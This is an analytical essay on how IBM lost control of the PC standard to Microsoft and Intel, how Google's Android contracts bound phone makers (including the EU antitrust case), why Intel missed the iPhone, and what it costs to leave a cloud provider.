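IBM's safeguards against depending on Intel lasted for about one generation of chips. Intel introduced the next processor, the 386, in 1985 and refused to give AMD the design. AMD did not sell its own version until 1991. IBM's shareholding did not let it choose Intel's customers, and its right to make the 286 may even have hurt IBM by giving it a reason to stay with the older chip. IBM sold the last of its Intel shares in 1987.

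### How the standard left IBM's hands

IBM wanted outsiders to write software and make add-ons for the PC, so it published the specifications in a technical manual. Martin Alpert, who ran a small technology company in Cleveland, switched his whole business to add-ons as soon as he heard that the IBM PC was coming, because customers had been waiting for a standard. On the first anniversary of the launch, Bradley went to a trade show and found a large ballroom full of people selling programs, games, network cards and improved video cards.

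A program written for the PC depended on the operating system (DOS), Intel's instruction set, and a small program called the BIOS (basic input/output system). The BIOS, which IBM stored in chips on the main circuit board, handled the keyboard, screen and disks. Of the three, IBM owned only the BIOS. Bradley, who wrote it, told Thomsen that he had worked from an appendix to Microsoft's standard contract with manufacturers, which specified what a computer had to provide to run Microsoft's software. So the BIOS followed an interface that Microsoft already offered to every manufacturer.

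Other companies could not legally copy the BIOS, but they could write one that did the same things. Usually, one group of engineers described exactly what IBM's BIOS did, and a second group, who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from the description. Compaq, a new company in Texas, had a compatible computer within about a year of the PC's launch. By March 1983 there were more than 20 clones. Bradley thinks IBM's published manual saved the cloners only about two months.

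Early clones were not all fully compatible with the IBM PC. According to *Opening the Beige Box* (2009), a set of lecture slides on the PC's history, people tested compatibility with two programs, Microsoft's Flight Simulator and the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3. Both used undocumented features of IBM's hardware to run faster, so they worked only on a machine that matched the PC almost exactly. Once a clone could run them, customers had little reason to pay extra for IBM's version.

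By 1983 IBM could also no longer freely change the design of its own computer, because existing software and accessories depended on it. When Bradley's group tested the PC's successor, the XT, some programs failed because they relied on parts of the BIOS being at particular addresses in memory, and the engineers had to put everything back at those addresses. Customers also complained when IBM closed a small hole in the back panel, because another company's light pen cable ran through it.

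Changes in PC technology could now start with companies other than IBM. On 9 September 1986, Compaq announced a computer with Intel's 386 processor, when IBM had no immediate plans for one. No earlier maker of compatibles had been first with such an important advance. Compaq needed neither IBM's approval nor its technology, because the new processor came from Intel and still ran existing software.

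Bresnahan and colleagues describe the industry as one of "divided technical leadership". Different firms lead in different parts of the computer, and each can improve its own part without asking the others. This makes it hard for any one company to direct the whole. IBM decided when its mainframe customers got a new generation, but in personal computers Intel decided when a new processor was ready, and any manufacturer could be the first to use it. Divided leadership also makes it easier for a firm that leads in one part to extend its influence into the next. IBM was trying to do that from the computer itself, and Microsoft and Intel could do it from their parts.

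### The PS/2, OS/2 and Windows

IBM responded by redesigning the PC. The more powerful models in the new line, the PS/2, had a new internal connection for expansion cards, called Micro Channel, which IBM owned. Bresnahan and colleagues date the announcement to 1988, but IBM's product reference for the new machines is dated 6 April 1987 (IBM, 1987).

Micro Channel improved on the original design, which had too few addresses for all the cards that other companies went on to produce. Users had to set tiny switches by hand whenever they added a card, and Micro Channel let software do this instead. But old expansion cards didn't fit, and IBM stopped selling the PC/AT, then its best-selling model, in the United States to push customers towards the new line. It also raised the patent fees it charged other manufacturers.

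The PS/2 sold well at first. In 1987 Lowe, by then back in charge of IBM's personal computers, expected deliveries to reach a million within months of the launch (Tech Monitor, 1987). But some observers already believed that IBM's share was falling because the market was growing so quickly.

Other manufacturers rejected IBM's new design. In the summer of 1988 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and several others announced a rival connection called EISA, which accepted the old cards as well as new ones. They were telling customers that the PC standard no longer depended on IBM. The fight over cards turned out not to matter much, because within a few years most PCs used PCI, a newer connection developed by Intel.

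The operating system followed a similar course. In 1985 IBM and Microsoft agreed to jointly develop a successor to DOS, which they called OS/2. This was IBM's best chance to regain a share of the operating system, which it had left to Microsoft. In 1987 IBM promised OS/2 for the first quarter of 1988 and, according to Tech Monitor's *IBM seeing record year for micros*, insisted that it would be early. But Microsoft kept developing Windows, which ran on top of DOS and so worked with people's existing programs and computers. The partners fell out around 1989, and in 1990 Microsoft released Windows 3.0, which competed directly with OS/2.

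Gates later said that IBM was ten times Microsoft's size and used everything it had against Windows. But IBM was in a poor position to fight, because its own customers wanted computers that ran Microsoft's software. eWeek, citing the record of the later antitrust trial, reports that when IBM refused to stop promoting OS/2 and its SmartSuite office programs, Microsoft raised IBM's licence fees, was late in licensing Windows 95 to it, and withheld technical and marketing support. The 1980 contract had protected IBM from price rises, but IBM had no such protection for later products.

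### Microsoft's terms for everyone else

The best evidence of what Microsoft could demand from other computer makers is the US Justice Department's 1994 *Competitive Impact Statement*, which explains the government's settlement with Microsoft. The case never went to trial, so the document presents the government's allegations and what it said it could have proved.

From 1988, Microsoft persuaded many manufacturers to sign "per processor" licences, under which they paid Microsoft for every computer they sold with a particular type of processor, whether or not it came with Microsoft's software. Suppose a company sells 100,000 such computers a year and pays Microsoft $15 for each, and a rival offers its operating system for $10. Under an ordinary licence, the company could save $100,000 by putting the rival system on 20,000 machines. Under a per processor licence, it would still owe Microsoft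 the full $1.5 million, so the rival system would add $200,000 to its costs, and even a free one would not save it any money.

Per-processor licences covered 20% of the copies of MS-DOS that Microsoft sold to manufacturers in its 1989 financial year and 60% in 1993. Some contracts ran for up to five years and required manufacturers to buy a minimum quantity. A manufacturer that had paid for more copies than it used lost the balance unless it renewed its contract.

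| Operating system | Share of sales to PC makers, 1993 |
|---|---|
| MS-DOS (Microsoft) | about 79% |
| PC-DOS (IBM's version of the same system) | about 13% |
| OS/2 | about 4% |
| DR-DOS (Digital Research) | about 3% |
| Unix | about 1% |

Manufacturers signed because they worked on thin margins and believed many of their customers would insist on Microsoft's software. Microsoft had control in the strict sense, because it could impose a condition that covered even computers sold without its software. The licences made it harder for competitors to break in, but they did not create that control. The Justice Department says Microsoft's share had been above 70% for almost a decade, so Microsoft was dominant before it began using the licences in 1988. The settlement banned per processor licences and minimum purchases, and limited new contracts to one year, which the manufacturer could renew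 for a second.

### Did IBM lose through its contracts or its organisation?

Fine, the MIT professor who compared Intel's chip plants with Ford's car plants, blames IBM's decision to buy the computer's two most valuable parts, the processor and the operating system, from outside firms. He argues that those firms became more important to customers than IBM. Intel's slogan "Intel Inside", introduced in 1991, reflected this shift. People shopping for a PC learned to ask which processor it had and whether it ran Windows, and had less reason to care who assembled it.

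Bresnahan and colleagues defend IBM's decision to buy the processor and operating system from suppliers. They point out that standards for business PCs were about to settle, that Apple and Digital Research were both preparing products, and that IBM's normal process would have taken two or three years to reach a design. If IBM had insisted on making both components itself, its computer might have been excellent, but it would have come too late to attract software developers.

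They date the loss later, to when the PC group stopped being independent. By 1984 the group had more than $4 billion in revenue, enough to make it the world's third-largest computer company on its own. Its success brought it into conflict with the rest of IBM. The group sold through shops such as Sears, so IBM's salesmen lost commissions. Its cheaper home computer, the PCjr, failed publicly, and the mainframe divisions worried that corporate customers would begin to doubt IBM's reliability. When faulty hard drives from a sole supplier damaged the PC/AT, other managers accused the group of ignoring IBM's rule about second sources.

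In 1983 Estridge lost his direct line to the chief executive. In January 1985 another division took over sales to dealers, and Estridge soon moved to a different job. New PCs then went through the same rounds of consultation as mainframes, and came out later and cost more than the clones. Bresnahan and colleagues see the PS/2 as a product of this process. Managers of IBM's large systems valued Micro Channel because it would help PCs reach data on mainframes, something few PC customers wanted yet. The PC group also no longer had a manager who could make quick decisions with Microsoft. Relations with Microsoft worsened when the mainframe side backed an alliance with the computer maker DEC to promote Unix, a rival operating system.

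Bradley, who worked on the PC for years, gives a supporting example. He thinks IBM should have licensed its BIOS and the PC's design to other manufacturers, which might have kept IBM alongside Intel and Microsoft as a supplier to the whole industry. IBM refused to license its basic mainframe software, so it would not license the BIOS either. But he doubts a different decision would have changed the result much.

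This account explains very well why IBM lost its lead in building PCs, but less well why Microsoft and Intel gained control. Compaq was quick and independent, as IBM's PC group had once been, and it had no mainframes to protect. It led the industry in 1986, but it never set the terms for other PC makers, because Microsoft and Intel sold the same products to its competitors. An independent IBM group might have stayed the largest PC maker for much longer, but it would have faced the same problem. So Fine seems to be right about where control ended up, and Bresnahan and colleagues about how quickly IBM's position collapsed.

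Antitrust law may also be part of the explanation. The US government had been suing IBM since 1969 for monopolising the computer business, and Trifunovic points out in *When the IBM PC Came to Town* that the case had been going on for more than a decade when IBM decided to build the PC. Lowe remembered IBM in the late 1970s as on the defensive, fighting the Justice Department at home and other legal battles abroad. A company in that position had reasons not to take exclusive rights to software that a new industry might depend on.

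There is little direct evidence that antitrust concerns influenced IBM's contract with Microsoft. Sams said he made his decision because he wanted to be rid of the software problem, and antitrust is not among the considerations that Bresnahan and colleagues list for IBM's entry. The evidence is stronger for IBM's patent licensing. IBM held about 11 patents that covered much of the PC, and Bradley says they were a far better defence against cloners than the BIOS was. Yet for the first few years IBM licensed them cheaply to almost anyone. Bradley suspects that this was one of the ways out of the antitrust suit, though he stresses that he is not a lawyer and wasn't in the room. The clone makers were well established by the time IBM raised its fees in the second half of the 1980s. The government had dropped the suit in January 1982, so fear of it cannot explain IBM's later decisions about the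 PS/2 or OS/2.

An exclusive licence for DOS might not have saved IBM either. Paterson had copied CP/M in a few months from its manual, and someone could have copied DOS the same way. Digital Research eventually did, with DR-DOS, which ran the same programs, but not until 1988. Even two or three years without a copy in the early 1980s would have let IBM sell more computers to customers who had no alternative. Exclusivity might also have sent software writers to a more open rival, since many of them were counting on a standard that would reach beyond IBM. IBM might have done better to ask for a share of whatever Microsoft earned from other manufacturers. It would then have profited from the clones, even without controlling them, and Microsoft, still tiny in 1980, badly wanted the contract.

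## Smartphones: Android, Intel's refusal and Apple's own chips

IBM got no share of what Microsoft later earned from the PC's operating system. Makers of Android phones did better, because Google gave them the operating system for free and paid many of them part of its advertising revenue. But Google came to decide which versions of Android they could sell, on watches and televisions as well as phones. In the same years, Intel missed the chance to make the iPhone's processor. Apple bought the first one from Samsung and later designed its own.

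### Why Google gave Android away

Android's founders were already planning to give the system away before Google bought it. According to people who were there, quoted in Slashdot's *How Google bought Android according to folks in the room*, phone makers would get the software free, while phone companies would pay for services such as contacts and data storage. Andy Rubin, who ran the start-up, offered it to Samsung first. In a recollection from a book by the journalist Fred Vogelstein, cited in PhoneArena's *Did you know Samsung could buy Android first*, 20 Samsung executives listened in silence and then asked how six people were going to build such a thing. Google bought the company two weeks later, in 2005.

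Google made nearly all its money from its search engine, and the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) reports that Google saw early how much the move from desktop computers to phones would change that business. Phones are a complement to search, because people who carry one can search more often and see more advertisements. Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft manager, wrote in 2002 that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements", meaning they try to get many firms to sell near-identical versions until the price falls close to cost. The essay *Laws of Tech* develops Spolsky's idea and treats Microsoft's licensing of DOS to every PC maker as the classic case. Cheaper PCs meant that more were sold, and each one needed an operating system.

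Google could easily earn more by giving Android away than by charging phone makers for it. Suppose it earned $15 in advertising over the life of each phone. Charging makers $10 for the system would raise that to $25 a phone, but Google would still earn more in total from a free system if that put Android on over two-thirds more phones.

Google also needed protection against whoever else might own the phone's operating system. The Commission found that in 2016 people made more than 95% of their searches on Android phones through Google, compared with less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. Some of that gap probably reflects the kind of person who bought a Windows phone, but it is wide enough that Google had good reason to fear Microsoft supplying the phone software. On the iPhone, Google has to share revenue with Apple.

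### How the contracts worked

Anyone may download Android's source code, change it and install the altered version, called a fork, on a phone. But the open code covers only the basic features. Google kept back its own apps, including the Play Store, where nearly all Android users get their software, and some of the interfaces that other companies' apps rely on. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026), the technical gap between those interfaces and the open code widened year after year, and apps that needed the interfaces did not work properly on a fork without expensive repairs.

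Phone makers told the Commission that the Play Store was a "must-have", since customers expected to find it on a new phone and could not lawfully download it themselves. According to Wolters Kluwer's *AG Opinion in Google Android*, a maker had to accept Google's limits on Android forks before it could sign the app deal that included the Play Store, and only makers with that deal could sign a revenue-sharing deal.

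| Contract | What the maker got | What the maker agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-fragmentation agreement | Permission to sign the app deal | To sell no device running a version of Android that Google had not approved |
| Distribution agreement | Google's apps, including the Play Store | To pre-install Google Search and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser |
| Revenue share agreement | Part of Google's advertising revenue | To pre-install no rival search service across an agreed range of products |

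The anti-fragmentation agreement was the strictest because it covered even devices without Google's apps. A maker could not keep the Play Store on its main phones while trying out an Android fork on one cheap model.

Amazon ran into this when it looked for companies to build phones and tablets with Fire OS, its fork of Android. HTC, Sony, Samsung, LG and ZTE all turned Amazon down because they feared breaking their agreements with Google, according to a press release from South Korea's competition regulator, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC, 2021). In 2011, one manufacturer, K-Touch, sold phones with the Chinese company Alibaba's fork, and Google cut off K-Touch's access to the Play Store. In 2012, Acer cancelled an Alibaba phone at the last minute after Google warned it.

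Google's staff knew that Android gave the company power over phone makers. In August 2010 Dan Morrill, a manager in the Android group, wrote in an email that Google was "using compatibility as a club" to get phone makers to do what it wanted. Gruber (2011) quotes the line from a New York Times report. The email became public through a lawsuit by Skyhook, which, according to BGR, accused Google of interfering with Skyhook's contract to put its services on Motorola's Android phones.

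The revenue share worked much like Microsoft's per-processor licences. If a maker sells 10 million phones a year and Google pays it $3 for each, a rival search engine that wants to be on just 1 million of them has to make up the full $30 million, or $30 for each phone it is on. Google gradually replaced these deals with device-by-device ones, and the last of the original kind ended in March 2014.

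### The European case

In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for these contracts and gave it 90 days to end them. The Commission objected to Google bundling Search and Chrome with the Play Store, paying for exclusivity, and banning forks on devices without Google's apps. It did not object to Android being free or open, and it accepted that Google could set technical rules for phones that carried Google's apps.

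Google replied that the bundle paid for a free operating system, and that forks would have split Android into versions that couldn't run the same apps. The phone makers HMD and Gigaset and the browser company Opera supported Google in court. The Commission answered that the Play Store alone brought in billions of dollars a year, and that Google would still have earned a lot from search without the restrictions.

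In September 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld most of the decision. It threw out the finding on the revenue-sharing deals because, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court largely confirms the Commission's decision* (2022), the Commission had not shown that those deals covered a significant part of the search market. The Commission had also made mistakes in calculating whether an equally efficient rival could have matched Google's payments, and had refused Google a hearing on the calculation. The court cut the fine by about 5%, to €4.125 billion.

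But the General Court still considered the payments as part of the context. The app deal let makers install a rival search app next to Google's, but revenue-sharing deals of one kind or the other ruled this out on more than half of the Google Android devices sold in Europe between 2011 and 2016.

On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's appeal, so the fine of €4.125 billion stands. According to its summary, *Google Android* (2026), the court held that the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without the contracts. The ruling therefore leaves open whether any fork would have succeeded. The General Court had acknowledged that Fire OS may have failed for other reasons too, but noted that some of these, such as the missing Play Store, also came from Google's policies.

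*Appendix C* to a 2025 decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority describes the contracts Google introduced for Android makers after 2018. A maker now pays Google a fee for each device that carries the Play Store and certain other apps, while Search and Chrome have separate, free licences. Google then pays the maker for every device that displays Search and Chrome where Google wants them. In 2024 these payments covered at least the whole fee for each of the five largest Android makers in Britain, which also received revenue-sharing payments. As under the old contracts, they paid nothing overall for Google's apps. The regulator concluded that the payments deter makers from backing a competing platform.

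The contracts now cover AI. Samsung receives financial benefits for promoting Google's Gemini assistant on its phones. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI assistants, including the ability to start one by voice.

Under these deals, Google pays the phone makers, and they accept its conditions. Judging the relationship by who pays whom would wrongly suggest that the makers are in control.

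### Samsung's attempts to leave

Samsung had more reason than any other phone maker to want its own operating system, and Google knew this. Stratechery's *The Real Reason Andy Rubin left Android* cites a Wall Street Journal report, via Business Insider, that Rubin told Google executives that Motorola, the phone maker Google had bought, was a hedge against Samsung growing too powerful.

Samsung launched an operating system called Bada in 2009, and InDaily's *Samsung Z marks break from Android* (2014) reports that it largely failed because app developers took little interest. The company then developed Tizen with Intel. Samsung announced a Tizen phone for Russia in June 2014 and postponed it in July. The first Tizen phone to go on sale was the Z1, launched in India in January 2015 for $92. Samsung's main phones still run Android, although Smith (2015), in *At last Samsung finally has a phone*,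 thought the Z1 might start to end Samsung's dependence on Google.

Samsung's contract left it free to build a new system from nothing, with no apps, but barred it from forking Android, which would have been much easier and brought most of the apps along. Fortune (2014) points out that Amazon's and Xiaomi's versions of Android were close enough to Google's that developers could convert their apps easily. Xiaomi had just overtaken Samsung in China, where Google's contracts mattered far less because phones there do without the Play Store. Amazon's phone failed in the United States, so a fork did not guarantee success.

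Samsung's watches show this most clearly. In August 2013 it released the Galaxy Gear, which ran Samsung's own fork of Android and came with 70 apps from other companies. The Korean regulator says Google objected that the apps broke the agreement, and Samsung moved its watches to Tizen, which had no watch apps. Samsung's hardware was good enough to keep its Tizen watches going for eight years, but in August 2021 it dropped Tizen and released the Galaxy Watch 4 with Google's system.

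### Did phone makers underestimate Android?

Samsung's refusal to buy Android in 2005 resembles the PC story, except that its executives doubted that six people could write an operating system, not that smartphones would sell. Their doubt was reasonable, because the start-up lacked the engineers and money that Google later supplied.

Price, speed and skill are enough to explain why phone makers later chose Android. Android was free and ready to use, and by 2011 it was on more than 300 phone and tablet models, according to Fortune's *How Android came to dominate* (2011). Most phone makers were also bad at this kind of software. An analyst at the research firm IHS Technology told Fortune in 2014 that Google was better at building apps than Samsung, whose strength was hardware. None of these reasons depends on a low forecast of demand, and a maker that expected huge sales would have wanted Android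 even more.

A low forecast could have affected phone makers' decision to give up rights. Ahn (2023), in *Latest Developments in Competition Law and Policy*, speaking for the Korean regulator, called Google's strategy "open-first, closed later". In his account, Google attracted makers with open code and imposed the restrictions once they depended on it. But the General Court found that Google had enforced the limits on forks since Android began. If so, the clause hardly changed, but its value grew. The Korean regulator puts Android's share of the operating systems that phone makers could license at 38% in 2010 and 87.4% in 2012. A maker that promised not to sell forks in 2010 gave up very little, since it could still choose from several other systems, but by 2012 there was almost nothing else to license.

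The promise also covered products that most makers weren't yet selling. Samsung gave up the right to put its own version of Android on a watch before it had a significant watch business. Here the makers do seem to have done what IBM did, giving something away because the market for it did not exist yet.

Even so, better forecasting would probably not have saved the phone makers. A maker that foresaw everything and refused to sign would have been selling phones without the Play Store against competitors that had it. Refusing would have made sense only if several of the largest makers did it together, early, and backed the same alternative, but Google could deal with them one at a time.

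### Intel and the iPhone

With the iPhone, the supplier, Intel, is said to have underestimated the market, rather than the buyer, Apple. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive, told The Atlantic in 2013 that Apple had wanted a particular chip at a particular price "and not a nickel more", and that this price was below Intel's forecast cost. He said the forecast turned out to be wrong "and the volume was 100x what anyone thought".

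Otellini also said this wasn't something Intel could "make up on volume", which makes the cost forecast more important than the sales forecast. If a chip costs $12 to make and the customer pays $10, Intel loses $2 million on a million chips and $200 million on 100 million. A higher sales forecast would have made the deal look worse unless the extra volume brought the cost of each chip below the price. That can happen in chip making, because engineers get more working chips out of each batch as they gain experience and the design cost is spread over more chips. On Otellini's account, Intel's mistake was to treat its cost as fixed when volume would have lowered it.

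The Chip Letter's *How Intel Missed the iPhone* rejects most of this account and argues that Intel took phone chips seriously. In 1997 Intel acquired StrongARM, a line of fast, low-power processors, from the computer maker DEC as part of a $700 million deal. The chips used an instruction set from ARM, a British company that licenses its designs to many chip makers. Intel renamed the line XScale and put 1,400 engineers on it. It was already selling phone chips for $10 to $20, and in 2005, around the time of the talks with Apple, Otellini was urging the company to consider chips for $10 or less. Intel also sold Apple a memory chip for the first iPhone, in a part of the market where price probably mattered more than it did for processors.

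The Chip Letter also doubts that anyone could have failed to foresee a hit, since Apple sold nearly 40 million iPods in 2006. Otellini could not have known that figure, which is from the year after the talks. But Apple sold 150 million iPhones in 2013, so his "100x" implies a forecast of 1.5 million, which is tiny for a company already selling iPods by the million. Either Intel's forecast was extremely low or Otellini was exaggerating.

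Otellini may not have known what the chip was for. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, was extremely secretive, and The Chip Letter suggests that he described only the performance, power use and price he wanted, perhaps as if for a new iPod. The essay presents this as a guess. Both men are dead, and Otellini was vague about whether Intel had lost the contract or passed on it.

There is firmer evidence that Intel lacked a suitable product it wanted to sell. Otellini was betting on x86, the instruction set Intel had used in PCs since the 1980s. In 2005 he promised an x86 chip that would run Windows on a handheld computer by 2010, but at the time every x86 chip used far too much power for a phone. XScale could have worked, but it was losing money, and Intel sold its phone chip business to the American firm Marvell for $600 million in mid-2006, months before Apple unveiled the iPhone. Stratechery's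 *Paul Otellini's Intel* similarly argues that a licensed instruction set did not fit how Intel saw itself.

Apple didn't need a chip as fast as Intel's. Intel was demonstrating a phone chip that ran at over 1 gigahertz. Apple bought a modest processor from Samsung that normally ran at about 667 megahertz, and slowed it to 412 megahertz to save the battery.

So a low forecast was at most one of several reasons for Intel's refusal, and perhaps a minor one, because the company had already shifted its strategy away from the only chips Apple could have used.

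Winning the contract would not have given Intel the control over phones that it had over PCs, either, because phone makers had seen what happened there. In 2004 Intel added its own multimedia instructions to XScale. Software that used them would have run only on Intel's chips, and a former ARM executive quoted in The Chip Letter thinks some phone makers saw this as a threat to their freedom to buy elsewhere. ARM answered with its own multimedia instructions, which any of its licensees could use, and Samsung and Texas Instruments quickly adopted the new design. Phone makers accepted Google's terms for the operating system but kept a choice of processor suppliers.

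Intel missed out on the volume of chips that smartphones required. By the late 2010s, more than half of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's revenue came from smartphone chips. That money helped TSMC build the factories that ended Intel's long lead in manufacturing.

### Apple's own processors

Apple at first bought the iPhone's processor from a supplier, as IBM had done for the PC. In 2008, a year after the iPhone's launch, it paid about $278 million for P.A. Semi, a small chip design company in California. Its founder, Dan Dobberpuhl, had worked on low-power chips at DEC, where StrongARM began. Apple wanted the company's engineers and had little use for its existing products. In 2010 Apple bought a second design firm, Intrinsity, and released the A4, the first processor to carry Apple's name. With the A6 in 2012, Apple also designed the processor core instead of using one of ARM's.

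By 2008 Apple knew that people wanted the iPhone, so a low forecast played no part in its decision to design its own chips. High volume favours designing chips in-house over buying them. Spread over the iPhones Apple sold in 2013 alone, the price of P.A. Semi was less than $2 a phone, not including the engineers' salaries.

Apple also had older reasons to dislike depending on a chip maker. It had moved its Macs from IBM's processors to Intel's because IBM's used too much power for laptops. Then Intel was late with its 64-bit chips, so Apple had to write a 32-bit version of its operating system that it soon abandoned. Jobs told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that Intel was like a steamship, "not very flexible". He also didn't want to teach Intel things "which they could go and sell to our competitors". Fine and Whitney described this danger of a supplier repackaging one customer's knowledge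 for others, and a good price from Intel would not have removed it.

IBM could not have followed this plan in the 1980s, because PC software depended on an instruction set that Intel owned and on Microsoft's DOS. iPhone apps depended on Apple's own operating system and on ARM's instruction set, which ARM would license to anyone who paid. Apple could therefore buy processors from Samsung while iPhone sales were uncertain, then switch to its own once they were not, without asking app developers to start again.

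Apple outsourced chip manufacturing, as it did phone assembly. A chip plant needs huge volumes to pay for itself, and running one takes skills that Apple didn't have and could not have bought for $278 million. Samsung made Apple's processors up to the A7 in 2013, while selling phones that competed with the iPhone. In 2014 Apple moved production to TSMC. Adapting a chip to a different factory takes time and money, but Apple could make the move because it owned the design. A customer buying Samsung's own processors could not have done the same.

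Moving to TSMC made Apple dependent on another supplier, whose expansion it partly funded through its orders. The Chip Letter describes those orders as essential support for TSMC's investment in more advanced factories. Apple can still take its designs to another manufacturer, but very few can now make its most advanced chips.

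## Cloud computing: renting capacity and the cost of leaving

Apple could change chip manufacturers because it owned its designs. Companies that rent computers from a cloud provider likewise own their programs and data, but hardly any move them to another provider, though in principle they could at any time. *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that less than 1% of customers switch provider each year. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and that spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020.

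### Why renting makes sense at first

Suppose a server costs $1,000 a year to own, including electricity, space and staff, and $2,500 a year to rent, and the renter can hand it back at any time. A ticket seller needs 400 servers on its busiest days but only 100 on average. Owning all 400 would cost $400,000 a year, while renting servers as needed would cost $250,000. If a server costs k times as much to rent as to own, renting is cheaper whenever peak use is more than k times average use.

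Uncertain demand can also make renting cheaper. A new company might need 20 servers or, if its product catches on, 2,000. Owning 2,000 from the start costs $2 million a year. If the chance of success is 10%, renting costs $545,000 a year on average, because the company pays $5 million if the product succeeds and only $50,000 if it doesn't. If the company bought only 20 servers and the product took off, it would have to turn customers away.

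So a company can rent without underestimating demand. It can wait, see how large the market is, and then buy its own servers, whereas the computer maker had to choose in advance between making and buying a part.

Growth can make owning servers cheaper than renting them. With 2,000 servers in steady use, the company pays $5 million a year to rent what it could own for $2 million a year. If moving out costs $6 million, the move pays for itself in two years. At 20,000 servers the saving is $30 million a year, while the cost of moving may have risen much less, because engineers rewrite a program only once, however many servers run it. But large customers also get better discounts and tend to have more programs to rewrite.

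### Dropbox left and Snap stayed

Dropbox, which stores people's files online, kept them on Amazon's servers in its early years. It then wrote its own storage system, and by late 2015 it had moved about 90% of its users' data onto its own machines. According to its 2018 share prospectus, its payments to outside data centre providers fell by $92.5 million in 2016, while the costs of running its own equipment rose by $53 million, a net saving of $39.5 million. Its infrastructure costs fell by another $35.1 million in 2017, for a total of $74.6 million over two years.

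The $74.6 million total compares each year with the one before. Dropbox's revenue nearly doubled between 2015 and 2017, so its Amazon bill would presumably have grown had it stayed, and the move probably saved more than that. However, the total leaves out most of what Dropbox paid the engineers who designed the system.

Dropbox was unusually well placed to leave Amazon's cloud. Storage was its whole business, its demand was large and steady, and saving and fetching files needs few of the specialised services that cloud companies offer. Even so, it kept renting from Amazon for some of its work.

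Snap, the maker of the messaging app Snapchat, instead agreed to buy at least $400 million of cloud services a year from Google for five years, according to its 2017 share prospectus. It also agreed to spend $1 billion with Amazon over the same period, with annual spending rising from $50 million in 2017 to $350 million in 2021. Snap's revenue in 2016 was about $404 million. In the prospectus, Snap warned investors that it had built its systems around Google's services, "some of which do not have an alternative in the market".

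Renting lets a customer use less when demand disappoints, but Snap gave up part of that benefit by promising its two suppliers $3 billion. In 2018 the number of people using Snapchat every day fell for the first time, and the minimum payments did not change. Having two suppliers presumably gave Snap some bargaining power, but its commitment was a bet on growth, much like buying the servers.

### What it costs to leave

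Cloud companies let customers bring data in free and charge them for taking it out. At Amazon's published prices, sending out large volumes costs about 5 cents a gigabyte, and storage costs about 2 cents a gigabyte a month. Taking out a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs about $50,000, or two and a half months of storage. That is seldom enough to stop a customer from leaving for good. But a customer that stores a petabyte with Amazon and sends it to Google for analysis every month pays the $50,000 every month, which raises its bill to three and a half times the cost of storage alone. The fees are a much bigger obstacle to using two clouds than to switching between them. The CMA found that they affect smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data the most.

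By 2024 the big providers had begun to waive egress fees for customers who left altogether, but with time limits. In the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, Google argues that its 60-day limit is long enough. Civo, a small British provider, has dropped the fees completely.

For most companies, the largest cost of leaving a cloud provider probably comes from services with no equivalent elsewhere. A plain rented server running Linux is much the same everywhere. But each provider also sells its own databases, analysis tools and access-control systems, and a program that uses them will not run on another cloud until somebody rewrites it. Amazon had a similar problem as a customer of Oracle. Its retail business spent years moving 75 petabytes of data out of nearly 7,500 Oracle databases, and finished only in 2019.

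Many larger customers also promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount. Suppose a company has promised Amazon $10 million a year and uses exactly that much. If it moves $2 million of work to a rival that charges $1.5 million, it still owes Amazon $10 million, so it pays $11.5 million. Microsoft's per-processor licences deterred PC makers from switching in much the same way, but they covered every additional computer, while a cloud commitment covers a fixed sum. If the company's needs grow by 30%, rivals can compete for the extra $3 million on equal terms. The CMA concluded that rivals could profitably compete against these agreements and that, as they stand, they do not harm competition. It reached a similar view on providers' free credits, but warned that these could do harm if they became more generous.

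Microsoft's licensing terms for its other software also affect which cloud customers choose. Many companies depend on Windows Server and on SQL Server, Microsoft's database. In most cases they cannot use licences they already own on Amazon's or Google's cloud. They can rent the software there instead, but Amazon and Google have to buy it from Microsoft, sometimes at a higher price than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. Customers use some of these products far more on Microsoft's cloud than on the others, and the CMA thought the gap was so large that the licence terms must be part of the reason.

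The last cost is staff. Engineers who have spent years on one provider's tools have to learn another's, and a company that has always rented may employ nobody who can run a data centre. It then depends on its provider for knowledge as well as capacity. Fine and Whitney distinguish these two kinds of dependence, and dependence for knowledge is the more dangerous. AI may reduce both this cost and the cost of rewriting programs. In 2026 the CMA said it expected AI coding agents to make switching easier "at least to a degree".

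### The British decision and what followed

The CMA's decision, published on 31 July 2025, gives market shares as ranges for Britain and the European Economic Area combined. Infrastructure here means basic computing, storage and networking, and platform services are the tools for building and running applications on that infrastructure.

| Provider, 2024 | Infrastructure | Platform services |
|---|---|---|
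| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

A low switching rate could mean that customers are content, and many told the CMA that they valued the quality and innovation they were getting. The CMA also relied on evidence that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, and that new competitors would have to spend enormous sums on data centres, which they could not recover if they failed. The 1% figure covers only moves between clouds, so it leaves out companies that moved to their own data centres, as Dropbox did.

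The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board give priority to investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have strategic market status in cloud services, the designation Google already has in search, but it did not order either company to do anything. The regulator can revise rules made under that status if they work badly. As an illustration, the inquiry calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost British customers about an extra £500 million a year, but it did not estimate the actual overcharge.

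The board did not follow the recommendation in full. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), dated 31 March, announced that it would keep talking to both companies about cloud and open a formal investigation only into Microsoft's business software. In return, AWS and Microsoft offered a set of changes:

- Customers get 180 days to move their data out free of charge, up from 90 days at AWS and 60 at Microsoft, and they qualify even if they move only one service.
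- Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than the cost of transferring data between them.
- Both companies will connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

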